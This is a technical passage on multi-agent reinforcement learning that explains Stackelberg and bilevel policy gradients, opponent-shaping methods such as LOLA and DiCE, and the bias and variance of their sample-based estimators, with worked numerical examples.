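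No learning steps are needed to find it. At the best response, the follower's gradient is zero: ∇₂V²(θ¹, θ²*) = 0. This must remain true as θ¹ changes, so differentiating it gives

∇₁∇₂V² + (∇₁θ²*) ∇₂²V² = 0.

Solving for ∇₁θ²* and applying the chain rule gives the leader's total derivative:

∇₁V¹ − (∇₁∇₂V²) (∇₂²V²)⁻¹ ∇₂V¹.

LOLA's shaping term has the same outer factors, but with the step size η where this formula has −(∇₂²V²)⁻¹. The inverse Hessian accounts for how far the follower will move before its gradient is zero again, which is farther where its return is nearly flat than where it curves sharply. If a follower already at its optimum takes many small steps, the K-step derivative given earlier converges to this one.

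In the earlier worked example, V¹ = 2y + xy − x² and V² = xy − y²/2, so the follower's best response is y = x. Substituting it gives the leader a return of 2x, which increases with x. Two naive agents settle at x = y = 0, where agent 1's return is 0. If agent 1 differentiates through one step with η = 0.1, they settle at x = y ≈ 0.22, where its return is about 0.44. A Stackelberg leader accounts for the follower's full adjustment rather than one step of it, so it keeps raising x.

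The inverse exists if the follower's Hessian has no zero eigenvalues. This holds, for example, when the follower minimises a strongly convex loss, one that curves upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The condition typically fails for neural networks, because many changes to their weights barely affect the output. If the follower has several equally good responses, the best response may jump from one to another, and it has no derivative where it jumps.

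A common remedy is to add a constant ν to the curvature, replacing −(∇₂²V²)⁻¹ with (νI − ∇₂²V²)⁻¹. Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, point out that this moves the update from the total derivative at ν = 0 toward the ordinary gradient as ν grows. When ν is much larger than the curvature, the matrix is close to I/ν, so the leader in effect uses a LOLA-style shaping term with a step size of 1/ν.

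### The actor as leader and the critic as follower

Zheng, Fiez and colleagues applied the total derivative inside a single agent. The actor leads, and the critic follows by fitting its value estimates to the actor's current policy. With actor parameters θ, critic parameters w, actor objective J and critic loss L, the actor follows

∇_θ J − (∇_θ∇_w L) (∇_w² L)⁻¹ ∇_w J.

In a one-step toy problem, ordinary actor and critic updates circled the solution many times before reaching it, while the Stackelberg updates reached it almost directly. On simulated control tasks, the Stackelberg versions with the actor as leader matched or beat the standard algorithms. On CartPole, a pole-balancing task, the Stackelberg version with one critic update per actor update did better than the standard version with 80. The gain was smaller for soft actor-critic, whose entropy bonus already dampens the circling.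 Making the critic the leader worked less well.

In *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients*, Prakash, He and colleagues (2026) traced the instability of these earlier algorithms to the inverse Hessian. The usual way to multiply by the inverse without computing it is conjugate gradient, an iterative method that can produce large errors when some of the Hessian's eigenvalues are close to zero. In a test on 100 small neural networks, its average error was well above its typical error, which suggests that it was occasionally off by a very large amount.

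The BLPO algorithm instead samples a few columns of the Hessian and uses them to build an approximation that is easy to invert. It also updates the critic several times per actor update. With 15 random seeds per task, BLPO learned clearly better policies than PPO on two simulated walking and hopping tasks, and did about as well or better on the others. It took longer to run, especially on simple tasks. The convergence proof assumes a critic that is linear in its parameters, but the experiments used neural networks and clipped the inverse-Hessian product to prevent very large steps.

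These results are evidence that the total derivative can work at a moderate scale. They provide little evidence about separate agents, because here one program controls both levels and can inspect the critic freely.

### Learning the response directly

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bi-Level Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Coordination*, avoided the inverse Hessian by making the follower's response an explicit function. The follower's actor takes the leader's action as an input. The leader learns the value of each pair of actions and picks the action that is best for it once the follower has replied:

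a¹ = argmax over a of Q¹(s, a, π²(s, a)).

The algorithm, Bi-AC, needs no derivative through the follower's learning. Training is centralised, and both agents keep copies of the leader's critic and the follower's actor, so they can compute the same pair of actions and move simultaneously.

In one test game, the leader chooses A, B or C and the follower chooses X, Y or Z. Only four of the nine combinations pay anything:

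| Leader's choice | Follower's choice | Leader earns | Follower earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | X | 20 | 15 |
| B | X | 30 | 0 |
| B | Y | 10 | 5 |
| C | Z | 5 | 10 |

The pair A and X is not a Nash equilibrium, since the leader would gain by switching to B. But a leader that expects the follower to answer B with Y stays with A, because it would get 10 from switching instead of 20. Bi-AC settled on A and X in every run, while none of the five baselines ever did. In a fully cooperative game with a tempting but inferior equilibrium, Bi-AC found the best outcome in 90% of 100 runs, compared with 56% for the best baseline.

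In a simulated motorway merge with Bi-AC, the designated leader went first 72.2% of the time and the follower 25.2%, which leaves crashes in about 2.6% of cases. Independent Q-learners were less consistent about who went first but crashed in only about 0.5% of cases.

Bi-AC also solves a separate leader-follower game in every state, which can mislead a leader whose choice in one state affects whether the follower enters that state. Kudo, Tanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, built a three-state game around this problem. The leader earns a point each time the follower enters one of the states. The leader can then let the follower move on to a reward of 2, or send it back with a penalty of 1 so that it may enter again. Once the follower has entered, sending it back is better for the leader, but a follower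 that expects this too often stops entering.

The paper's method let the follower pass about 53% of the time, and the follower almost always kept coming. An ordinary policy gradient let it pass about 40% of the time, and the follower came less than half the time. Bi-AC's value update gave a similar result.

### A follower the leader cannot control

The method of Kudo and colleagues, BC-HG, is for a leader that can't change or differentiate through the follower's learning algorithm. It assumes that the follower has finished learning and maximises its return plus τ times the entropy of its policy, a bonus for randomness. Whatever algorithm the follower used, its optimal policy is then unique:

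π²(b | s) = exp[ (Q²(s, b) − V²(s)) / τ ].

Here Q² and V² are the follower's optimal values, including the entropy bonus. Differentiating the logarithm of this policy gives its response to the leader's parameters φ:

∇_φ log π²(b | s) = (1/τ) [ ∇_φ Q²(s, b) − E_b′ ∇_φ Q²(s, b′) ].

The leader multiplies this response by its own value, Q¹(s, b), and averages over play. The calculation involves no Hessian and no learning step. The average over b′ is difficult because it requires seeing what follows from several different actions in the same state, and in a large or continuous environment the leader may never visit a state twice.

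BC-HG gets around this with an identity for covariances: subtracting the average from either of two multiplied quantities gives the same expected product. The leader can therefore subtract the average from its own values instead, which its critic already estimates for every action:

(1/τ) E Σₜ γᵗ [ Q¹(sₜ, bₜ) − E_b′ Q¹(sₜ, b′) ] ∇_φ Q²(sₜ, bₜ).

The gradient of Q² comes from the rest of the same trajectory. It adds up the direct effect of φ on the follower's rewards and its effect on the probability of each next state, weighted by the follower's value there. (In a game where the leader acts, φ affects these through the leader's policy.)

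Kudo and colleagues tested BC-HG on a grid of 104 states, where the leader places penalties to steer the follower through a target cell. BC-HG beat the other methods at all three entropy weights. At the smallest weight, leaders trained with most of the other methods placed no penalties. Because the follower rarely varied its actions, these methods estimated its response poorly and were guided mainly by the cost of the penalties. BC-HG also improved fastest when the leader adjusted eight insulation and airflow settings in a simulated building.

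The leader in these experiments had access to the follower's policy and value function. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (Kusaka, Kudo and colleagues, 2026) removes that access. Its method, RE-HG, uses only observed behaviour to infer the follower's reward by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for a reward that would make that behaviour optimal.

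Many rewards fit the same behaviour. For any function h of the state, the reward r² + γE[h(s′)] − h(s) has the same optimal policy as r², but it changes the follower's value from V² to V² − h. This biases the leader's gradient, which depends on the follower's value in each next state, although it makes no difference when the goal is only to imitate the follower.

The leader's own updates help identify the follower's reward, because each update changes the environment the follower faces, and the same reward has to explain its behaviour in all of them. Kusaka and colleagues proved that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features and the environments differ enough, combining the estimates from each environment recovers the true reward up to an added constant. The constant doesn't affect the follower's choices, because it shifts all the follower's values equally.

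In a simulated building with eight zones, inferring the reward only once produced poor results and gradients with a norm of around 10⁷. Combining estimates across updates and discarding poorly determined directions reduced the norm to around 10. RE-HG outperformed a leader that knew the true reward. Kusaka and colleagues attribute this to smoother gradients, not better estimates, because the true reward was so steep that the informed leader got stuck in a local optimum. In two smaller games, RE-HG performed about as well as the informed leader. Each comparison used only three to five training runs.

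RE-HG still needs a model or simulator of the environment, and its theory, like BC-HG's, assumes that the follower has already reached its best response. This assumption suits a thermostat controller that re-optimises after every change to the building, but it poorly describes two agents that are both still learning. LOLA and LIO address that case by predicting or observing individual updates.

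## How is the gradient estimated from sampled play?

Except in small games that have a formula for the returns, an agent has to estimate its gradient from recorded episodes. An ordinary policy gradient is enough for the direct and anticipation terms. The shaping term is harder to estimate because it contains the mixed second derivative ∇₁∇₂V².

### A product of two scores

The probability of an episode is a product of the environment's transition probabilities and both agents' action probabilities. Only the action probabilities depend on the policy parameters. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, whose gradient with respect to θ¹ is agent 1's score:

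S¹ = Σₜ ∇₁ log π¹(aₜ¹ | sₜ).

Agent 2's score, S², has the same form. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so agent 2's policy gradient is

∇₂V² = E[ R² S² ],

where R² is agent 2's discounted return for the episode. The next step is to differentiate this with respect to θ¹. Agent 2's score contains only its own action probabilities, so θ¹ matters only through the probability of each episode, which contributes a factor of S¹:

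∇₁∇₂V² = E[ R² S¹ (S²)ᵀ ].

This works because the agents choose their actions independently, given what each has observed. If they drew a pair of actions from a joint distribution, the logarithm could contain a term that depends on both θ¹ and θ², and the formula would then need an extra part.

An action cannot affect a reward that came before it, so products that pair a reward with later actions average to zero. Foerster and colleagues leave these products out of LOLA's estimator. If Sₜ¹ and Sₜ² are the scores for actions up to time t, it becomes

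∇₁∇₂V² = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ² Sₜ¹ (Sₜ²)ᵀ ].

For example, in a one-round game, agent 1 chooses A with probability p and B otherwise, and agent 2 chooses A with probability q and B otherwise. Agent 2 earns 1 if both choose A and 0 otherwise, so V² = pq and the mixed second derivative is 1. At p = q = ½, each agent's score is 2 for choosing A and −2 for choosing B. Both agents choose A in a quarter of rounds, and the estimate in those rounds is agent 2's reward times the two scores, 1 × 2 × 2 = 4. The estimate is 0 in all other rounds, so the average is 1, which matches the mixed second derivative.

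The estimate of the mixed derivative is therefore unbiased, but the shaping term multiplies it by an estimate of ∇₂V¹. If both estimates come from the same N episodes, their errors are correlated, and the expected product is off by the covariance of the single-episode estimates divided by N. Computing the two estimates from separate batches of episodes avoids this bias.

### Why the noise grows with the horizon

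The mixed estimate multiplies the two agents' summed scores, S¹ and S² (the superscripts label the agents), and every extra round adds a random term to both sums. Suppose each agent picks one of two actions with equal probability, using a logistic policy, so that each action adds ½ or −½ to its score. After T rounds, agent 2 receives a reward of 1 regardless of the actions taken, so all the true derivatives are zero. The ordinary gradient estimate is S², with variance T/4, while the mixed estimate is S¹S², with variance T²/16. The mixed estimate therefore needs T/4 times as many episodes to reach the same error, or about 37 times as many when T is 150.

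Discounting limits this growth if the estimator omits actions that come after each reward. *A Variance-Reduced Cubic-Regularized Newton for Policy Optimization* (Sun, Zhang and Yang, 2025) found that an earlier formula for a single agent's Hessian paired the score up to each reward with the score for the whole episode. The bound on the size of its estimates grew in proportion to episode length. Stopping both scores at the reward gave a bound that does not depend on episode length.

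LOLA's estimator already ends both sums of scores at each reward's time step, but its bound is still large. In the worst case, the weights add up to Σₜ (t + 1)²γᵗ = (1 + γ)/(1 − γ)³, or about 30,600 at γ = 0.96, compared with 1/(1 − γ)² = 625 for an ordinary policy gradient.

Higher-order LOLA multiplies still more scores together. Foerster and colleagues consider its third derivatives difficult to estimate from samples for this reason.

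### Why differentiating the usual loss twice fails

Reinforcement learning programs rarely calculate scores explicitly. They construct a loss whose derivative is the policy gradient and leave the rest to automatic differentiation. In terms of returns, the usual objective for agent 2 is

Σₜ Rₜ² log π²(aₜ² | sₜ),

where the returns Rₜ² are recorded numbers. Differentiating once with respect to θ² gives the right answer on average. But this objective does not contain θ¹ at all. Agent 1's policy affected which episodes occurred, and the recorded data no longer show that dependence. Differentiating agent 2's learning step with respect to θ¹ therefore gives exactly zero, so the shaping term disappears without any error message.

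Taking both derivatives with respect to the same parameters also fails, though less obviously. This estimates only E[R ∇² log Pr], where Pr is the probability of the episode, but the true Hessian also includes E[R SSᵀ]. Liu and colleagues point out that the original reinforcement learning version of MAML leaves out this second term.

Both errors appear in the one-round game. If both agents choose A, the usual objective is log q. Its derivative with respect to q is 1/q = 2, which averages to the correct ½ over all rounds. Its derivative with respect to p is zero, so the mixed derivative is zero instead of 1. Its second derivative with respect to q is −1/q² = −4, which averages to −1 instead of the correct 0, since V² = pq is linear in q.

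### How DiCE keeps the missing dependence

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2018), in *DiCE*, introduced an objective that a program can differentiate any number of times. It multiplies each reward by

Mₜ = exp(τₜ − ⊥τₜ),

where τₜ is the sum of the log-probabilities of both agents' actions up to time t, and ⊥ is the stop-gradient operator. The exponent is always zero, so Mₜ always equals 1 and doesn't change the value of the objective. Its derivative is Mₜ∇τₜ, which puts the score back. Because Mₜ is still a factor in that derivative, another differentiation produces the next set of scores as well.

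Agent 2's DiCE objective is Σₜ γᵗ Mₜ rₜ². Differentiating it once with respect to each agent's parameters gives LOLA's estimator term by term, because ∇₁∇₂Mₜ = Mₜ Sₜ¹ (Sₜ²)ᵀ.

In the one-round game, M is pq divided by a frozen copy of itself. At p = q = ½ the frozen copy is ¼, so a round in which both agents choose A contributes 4pq. Its mixed derivative is 4 and its second derivative in q is 0. Since this outcome occurs in a quarter of rounds, all the averages are correct:

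| Derivative of V² | True value | Usual objective | DiCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| In q | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| In p and q | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Twice in q | 0 | −1 | 0 |

An alternative is to construct a new loss after each differentiation. This is cumbersome, and Foerster and colleagues show that the standard method can still give wrong derivatives if the reward depends on the policy parameters, as it does with an entropy bonus. In their example, the true second derivative is −4, but the rebuilt loss gives −2.

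### LOLA-DiCE

LOLA-DiCE uses the new objective to differentiate through agent 2's learning directly, without a Taylor expansion. One update for agent 1 goes as follows:

1. The agents play a batch of episodes with agent 1's current policy and a copy of agent 2's policy.
2. The program updates the copy with a gradient step on agent 2's DiCE objective and keeps a record of the calculation. It performs these first two steps K times.
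3. The agents play one more batch with the updated copy. The program differentiates agent 1's DiCE objective with respect to θ¹, including through the recorded updates.

Each update needs K + 1 batches of play, mostly against hypothetical versions of agent 2, so the method is practical mainly in a simulator.

Foerster and colleagues first checked the estimator against exact derivatives in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. With 100,000 samples, the correlation was 0.999 for the gradient and 0.97 for the Hessian. They then trained agents with batches of 64 episodes, each 150 rounds long. LOLA-DiCE agents learned to cooperate, while the original LOLA did not learn stably at this batch size. The original LOLA experiments had used batches of 4,000.

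The comparison doesn't show that DiCE makes each episode 60 times more informative. Basic DiCE and LOLA give the same estimator for the mixed derivative, but LOLA-DiCE also includes the anticipation term, evaluates agent 1's return at the predicted parameters, and can look several steps ahead. The results also came from only five runs.

### Baselines and critics

Subtracting a baseline from the reward also reduces noise in the estimate of the mixed derivative. In the one-round game, the average reward is ¼. Subtracting it changes the four possible estimates from 4, 0, 0 and 0 to 3, 1, 1 and −1. The mean is still 1, but the variance falls from 3 to 2.

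The baseline can depend on one agent's action, because the other agent's score still averages to zero. If we subtract the expected reward given agent 1's action and the expected reward given agent 2's action, then add back the overall expected reward, every estimate is exactly 1. A real learner has to estimate these expectations.

The original DiCE objective includes a baseline term (1 − M)b for each action, where M covers only that action. This reduces noise in the ordinary gradient but not in the mixed derivative, because a term that involves only one agent's action has no mixed derivative. *Loaded DiCE* (Farquhar, Whiteson and Foerster, 2019) identified two main weaknesses in DiCE, which were that it had no baseline for higher derivatives and that it could use only observed rewards, not a critic's estimates.

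Loaded DiCE fixes both problems by rewriting the objective in terms of advantages. The advantage Aₜ measures how much better the chosen actions are than the policies' average in that state. The new objective is

Σₜ γᵗ (Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁) Aₜ.

The difference in brackets always equals zero, but its derivatives do not. Let gₜ¹ and gₜ² be the scores for the actions at time t alone. With agent 2's advantage Aₜ², the mixed derivative becomes

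∇₁∇₂V² = E[ Σₜ γᵗ Aₜ² ( gₜ¹(Sₜ₋₁²)ᵀ + Sₜ₋₁¹(gₜ²)ᵀ + gₜ¹(gₜ²)ᵀ ) ].

Each advantage now multiplies only pairs that include an action from the current round. If time starts at zero, that leaves 2t + 1 pairs at time t, compared with (t + 1)² in LOLA's formula. The estimator is unbiased if the advantages are unbiased. A learned critic usually makes the advantages less noisy but somewhat biased.

Farquhar and colleagues compared the estimators on small random decision problems with known derivatives. When given the exact value function, Loaded DiCE needed much smaller batches than either DiCE or an improved baseline by Mao and colleagues (2019) to estimate derivatives up to third order with the same accuracy. Using the exact value function is the best case for Loaded DiCE, because a learned critic would be less accurate.

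### Which past actions can an estimator ignore?

Most of the remaining noise comes from pairing the current action with earlier ones. Rothfuss and colleagues (2018) simplify the estimator by leaving these pairs out, a method they call low-variance curvature (LVC). It estimates first derivatives correctly but gives biased second derivatives. Loaded DiCE compromises by multiplying the contribution of an action k rounds ago by κᵏ (Farquhar and colleagues write λ for κ). Setting κ to 1 keeps every pair, and setting it to 0 keeps only pairs from the same round.

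In two tasks that used MAML to train a simulated running robot, κ = 1 was too noisy. In one of them, learning was noticeably faster with a small positive κ than with κ = 0, though final performance was similar.

Neither test involved LOLA, where omitting these pairs could do more harm. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 can reward agent 2's cooperation only in the next round. That influence appears in the product of agent 1's current score, agent 2's earlier score and agent 2's current advantage. An estimator with κ = 0 omits this product and so loses much of the signal that leads to tit-for-tat.

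### Compositional bias

Noise in the predicted learning step can bias the gradient estimate, even when the estimate of every derivative is unbiased. Agent 1 calculates its gradient at agent 2's predicted parameters, which are estimated from samples. If f is the gradient as a function of those parameters, the average of f over noisy predictions generally differs from f at the average prediction.

For example, let f(y) = y², and suppose sampling noise gives a predicted y of 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability. The average prediction is 1, where f is 1, but the average of f is (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 1.25. If f were linear, the errors would cancel. Liu and colleagues call this compositional bias, and they bound the expected error in f by

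C [(1 + ηc)ᴷ − 1] σ / (c√N).

The symbols mean the following:

- C is the most that f can change per unit of change in the inner parameters.
- c is the most that the inner learner's gradient can change per unit of change in the same parameters.
- σ is the largest standard deviation of a single-episode gradient estimate at any inner step.
- N is the number of episodes per inner step, η is the inner step size and K is the number of steps.

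For a single step, the bound simplifies to Cησ/√N. With more steps, each error also changes the starting point of the next step. If c = 1 and η = 0.1, going from one step to five makes the bound about six times as large, so keeping it constant requires about 37 times as many episodes per step. If η = 1, it requires 961 times as many.

These figures are pessimistic because the formula bounds the average size of the error, including noise that cancels over many updates. For one step and a smooth f, the bias is roughly proportional to η²σ²/N, so doubling the batch roughly halves it. The paper's abstract gives a shorter version of the bound containing ηᴷ, which wrongly implies that adding small steps makes the error disappear. The full bound grows in proportion to Kη when ηc is small.

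Whether this is an error depends on what agent 1 is meant to predict. Liu and colleagues measure bias relative to an opponent that follows its exact expected gradient. A real opponent also learns from a limited number of episodes, so its next step is noisy. If agent 1's objective is its average return after such a step, it should average over the noise. But agent 1's gradient then needs another term for how θ¹ affects which episodes the opponent learns from, and the estimate of that term is also very noisy.

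### Hessian bias over several steps

The second bias comes from automatic differentiation. If a program differentiates the usual loss to obtain the Hessian H, the result is wrong. Every inner step after the first contributes a factor of I + ηH to the meta-gradient, so the bias grows with K.

Let e be the expected distance between the sampled and exact final parameters, which is the compositional bound without the factor C. Let Δ_M and Δ_H be the largest biases in the estimates of the mixed derivative and the Hessian. Liu and colleagues show that the bias of the whole meta-gradient is at most a constant times

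(1 + ηc + Δ_H)ᴷ⁻¹ (e + Δ_M + K − 1).

When K = 1, the first factor is 1 and the Hessian bias has no effect. This is why single-step methods that learn a reward or tune a discount factor, whose outer parameters do not directly affect which episodes occur, can use ordinary automatic differentiation without this bias. LOLA's outer parameters do directly affect which episodes occur, so Δ_M is a problem from the first step unless the program uses DiCE or an explicit product of scores.

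The formula is more useful for identifying which errors matter than for estimating their size. Its K − 1 term stays positive even if every estimate is perfect. The proof also assumes smoothness, which Liu and colleagues say does not hold in large tasks such as Atari games.

Larger batches reduce e, but not Δ_H or Δ_M if the program uses the wrong derivative. A smaller inner step size reduces the effect of both kinds of error but also weakens the shaping term. Adding inner steps is worthwhile only if the estimates are accurate enough to remain useful after repeated multiplication.

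Liu and colleagues tested the effect of K, the number of inner steps, by learning intrinsic rewards in a problem with 20 states and five actions. With one inner step, LVC and ordinary automatic differentiation matched the exact meta-gradient about equally well. With five, the LVC estimate still correlated fairly strongly with the exact meta-gradient, while the automatic differentiation estimate correlated weakly. Using LVC in a three-step method that tuned the learner's settings gave similar or better scores in almost all of the eight Atari games tested. In some games, the tuned agents still did no better than an ordinary actor-critic.

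### Which samples matter most to LOLA-DiCE?

Liu and colleagues also replaced parts of LOLA-DiCE's gradient with exact values in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, using one inner step, episodes of 100 rounds and ten random seeds. The inner gradient determines agent 2's predicted step, and the outer gradient measures how agent 1's return depends on both agents' parameters.

The agents failed to learn cooperation when the inner gradient was estimated from 128 episodes, but succeeded with 1,024. The outer gradient's accuracy also mattered, even when the inner gradient was exact. Making the inner gradient exact raised the correlation with the true meta-gradient from about 0.7 to 1.0 but improved returns only slightly. Liu and colleagues suggest that errors in the outer gradient had become the main limit by then.

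The inner step contributes two things, a predicted position for agent 2 and a derivative with respect to θ¹. To separate them, the program can calculate two versions of the updated parameters, θ′ and θ″, and use

⊥θ′ + θ″ − ⊥θ″.

This has the value of θ′ but the derivative of θ″. Improving either part raised returns, and improving the derivative helped more. Since DiCE's second derivatives are unbiased, this suggests that their variance is the larger problem. Reusing earlier episodes with importance weights also helped with both parts.

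The experiment that failed with 128 episodes used different step sizes from the original, which succeeded with 64. The original used an inner step size of 1 instead of 0.3, which gives the shaping term more weight, and a larger outer step. Liu and colleagues also found that results with the default settings depended heavily on the random seed, and the public code they adapted used only one. Judging how much data LOLA needs therefore requires knowing the step sizes, episode length and number of successful seeds as well as the batch size.

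### Estimators in 2025 and 2026

Loaded DiCE remains in use. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025) uses it to find weaknesses in cooperative agents. An agent trained only to lower its teammate's score can refuse to do the task, which teaches the teammate nothing. The method instead trains each such agent to earn its own reward alongside a "manipulator", which differentiates through the agent's learning and steers the agent towards policies that work well with some partner but expose weaknesses in others.

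Another option is to leave out the second derivative (the Hessian). *Personalized Federated Reinforcement Learning via Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2026) analyses this shortcut for MAML and separates two errors. Sampling error shrinks as the inner batch grows, but the error from omitting the Hessian does not. Its bound is ηLG even with unlimited data, where L bounds the curvature of the return and G bounds the size of its gradient. MAML still has a usable first-order gradient without the Hessian, whereas LOLA is reduced to LookAhead.

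*Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) models the opponent as acting on a belief that it updates by a known formula. As in LOLA, the agent uses the chain rule, but it differentiates through a short list of belief values instead of the opponent's policy parameters. This avoids LOLA's mixed second derivative but relies on the opponent's actual updates roughly following that formula.

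*The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) fits differentiable models to the other agents' observed actions and signals. The method then replays the recorded encounters with these models in place of the real agents and computes the gradient in a single backward pass. The gradient's accuracy depends on the fitted models, so the method can begin with random play to give them more varied data.

*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment, which uses only critic estimates and first derivatives. The method adds a product of the agent's past advantages and the other agents' current advantages to the agent's own advantage.

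## When can the same samples be used twice?

An outer update depends on how well a policy performs after its inner update, but the recorded episodes come from the policy before that inner update. The agent can either play again with the updated policy or reweight the old episodes to estimate how the updated policy would perform. Zheng and colleagues chose reweighting for LIRPG because a second episode would double the amount of play in each iteration.

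### LIRPG's correction

Let π be the old policy and π′ the updated one, with parameters θ and θ′. In any one state, the outer gradient requires a sum over actions of ∇π′(a | s) times the return R(a) that follows. Old episodes contain each action in proportion to π(a | s), so dividing by that probability corrects the count:

Σₐ ∇π′(a | s) R(a) = Σₐ π(a | s) [ ∇π′(a | s) / π(a | s) ] R(a).

The right-hand side is an average over the old policy's own actions, which an old episode can estimate. Summing over the episode gives LIRPG's formula,

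∇_θ′ J ≈ Σₜ Rₜ ∇π′(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ) = Σₜ wₜ Rₜ ∇ log π′(aₜ | sₜ),

where Rₜ is the task reward from time t onwards and wₜ = π′(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ) is the importance weight. If an update raises the probability of an action from 0.5 to 0.6, each recorded use of that action counts 1.2 times. With only two actions, each use of the other one counts 0.8 times.

Du and colleagues also reuse old play through importance sampling in LIIR, with the team advantage in place of the task return Rₜ.

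### What a per-action weight leaves out

The weight wₜ corrects only for the choice of action at time t. The states still occur as often as they did under the old policy, and the rewards in Rₜ still follow from the old policy's later actions.

Suppose an agent has two turns, steps forward with probability p on each, and earns 1 if it steps forward both times and 0 otherwise. Its expected return is p², with gradient 2p. After an update from p = 0.5 to p = 0.6, the correct gradient is 1.2. In the old data, a quarter of episodes succeed, and each of the two forward steps in those episodes contributes 1/0.5 = 2. The per-action estimate therefore averages (2 + 2)/4 = 1.

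Each omission accounts for half of the missing 0.2. The return after the first step reflects an agent that took the second step 50% of the time instead of 60%. The second step follows a successful first step in only 50% of the old episodes, but would do so in 60% of new ones.

If the two policies are identical, the estimate is exact on average, so its error shrinks as the inner step gets smaller. Moving p to 0.51 gives an estimate of 1 where the correct value is 1.02. The same change in policy causes a larger error in long episodes. If success required ten forward steps in a row, the move to 0.6 would make the per-action estimate about five times too small, and even the move to 0.51 would make it 16% too small. Per-action weights therefore suit updates that barely change the policy over the time between actions and the rewards they affect.

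In a team, reused samples must also be corrected for changes in the teammates' policies. Say two agents earn 1 if both choose A, and each raises its probability of choosing A from 0.5 to 0.6. At the new policies, the gradient with respect to agent 1's probability is 0.6, the probability that its teammate chooses A. If agent 1 reweights the old samples only for its own actions, its estimate is 0.5, because the samples still reflect its teammate's old policy. Multiplying by the teammate's weight for A, 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, gives the correct 0.6. LIIR's exact outer gradient evaluates all the updated policies together, but own-action weights would leave out the teammates' updates.

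### Weighting whole episodes

The full correction multiplies the weights of every action in the episode:

W = Πₜ π′(aₜ | sₜ) / π(aₜ | sₜ).

This is the probability of the whole episode under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. The environment's transition probabilities appear in both and cancel, so the agent does not need to know them. The correct gradient is then

∇_θ′ J = E[ W Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ ∇ log π′(aₜ | sₜ) ],

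with the average taken over old episodes. In the two-step example, W is 1.44 for a successful episode and each score is 1/0.6, so the average is 1.44 × 2/0.6 × ¼ = 1.2, as it should be.

The price is variance. A few episodes with large weights can dominate the average, so N weighted episodes are worth fewer than N new ones. The usual measure is the effective sample size, (ΣW)²/ΣW². The average weight is 1, so for a large batch this is close to N divided by the mean squared weight. (The formula ignores any relationship between the weights and the returns, so it is a guide and not an exact variance.)

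In the two-action example, weights of 1.2 and 0.8 occur equally often under the old policy. Their mean square is (1.44 + 0.64)/2 = 1.04. If the policy changes by the same amount at every step, the mean squares multiply:

| Weights multiplied | New probability | Mean squared weight | Effective share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action | 0.6 | 1.04 | 96% |
| One agent, 50 steps | 0.6 | 7.1 | 14% |
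| Two agents, 50 steps | 0.6 | 50.5 | 2% |
| Two agents, 50 steps | 0.51 | 1.04 | 96% |

So a thousand old episodes are worth about 140 new ones if one agent has changed and about 20 if both have. In the last row, the change in probability is a tenth as large, which makes the old data almost as good as new because the excess over 1 grows with the square of the change.

When an action's probability changes from p to p + ε, the mean squared weight is 1 + ε²/(p(1 − p)). A change of 0.1 gives 1.04 at p = 0.5 but 2.01 at p = 0.01. Policies close to tit-for-tat are nearly deterministic, so a modest change can make old episodes almost useless.

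A reward at time t depends only on actions up to t, so its importance weight can leave out later actions. The weights are then far less noisy for early rewards than for late ones. A low discount factor helps because it makes the late rewards count for little.

### Capping the weights

With one agent and 50 steps, the typical episode in this example has a weight of 0.36. About 3% of episodes have a weight above 5, and these account for a third of the total weight. Truncating every weight at 5 cuts the mean squared weight from 7.1 to about 2.0, but it also lowers the average weight from 1 to 0.83. The estimate then underweights the episodes that the new policy makes much more likely. Truncation thus reduces variance but adds bias, as per-action weights also do in a different way.

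PPO's clipping works on each action separately. It stops rewarding the policy for moving an action's weight beyond set limits, commonly 0.8 and 1.2. This keeps the per-action approximation reasonable, but doesn't make whole-episode weights reliable. The weights in the example are exactly 0.8 and 1.2, so a policy can stay within PPO's limits at every step and still reduce the effective sample size to 14% of the actual one after 50 steps.

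Clipping can also block a meta-gradient. Zheng and colleagues used PPO for the inner update in their robot-control experiments. Once an action's weight passes the clipping limit in the direction its advantage pushes it, that action contributes no gradient to the policy, and therefore none to the learned rewards.

### One batch for both gradients

LIRPG uses the same episode to update the policy, differentiate that update and evaluate the updated policy. The first two uses are compatible because the derivative should describe the update the agent actually made, which came from that episode. Evaluating the updated policy on the same episode introduces an error that importance weights do not remove.

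Like LOLA's shaping term, the meta-gradient is a product of two estimates, in this case the derivative of the update and the outer gradient. If both are computed from the same episodes, their errors are correlated and the product is biased.

Suppose an agent chooses A with probability 0.2 and B otherwise, and always earns 1. Neither action is better, so the true outer gradient is zero. The agent has a separate learned reward for each action. With a logistic policy, the score is 0.8 when the agent plays A and −0.2 when it plays B. For a small step the weights are close to 1, so these scores are also the single-round estimates of the outer gradient, and they average to zero.

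When the agent plays A, that sample contributes 0.8δλ to the derivative of the policy update with respect to A's learned reward, where δ is the policy's step size and λ the weight on the learned reward. The estimated outer gradient in the same round is 0.8, so the product is 0.64δλ. Since the agent plays A a fifth of the time, the average gradient for A's learned reward is 0.128δλ. The same calculation for B gives 0.032δλ. Both averages should be zero, but because A's is larger, the reward function comes to favour the rarer action for no reason.

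A baseline of 1 would remove the error here, because it would set every advantage to zero. A real baseline is imperfect and leaves some of the error. Larger batches reduce it more reliably. Splitting the batch between the two estimates eliminates the error but leaves each estimate with half the data.

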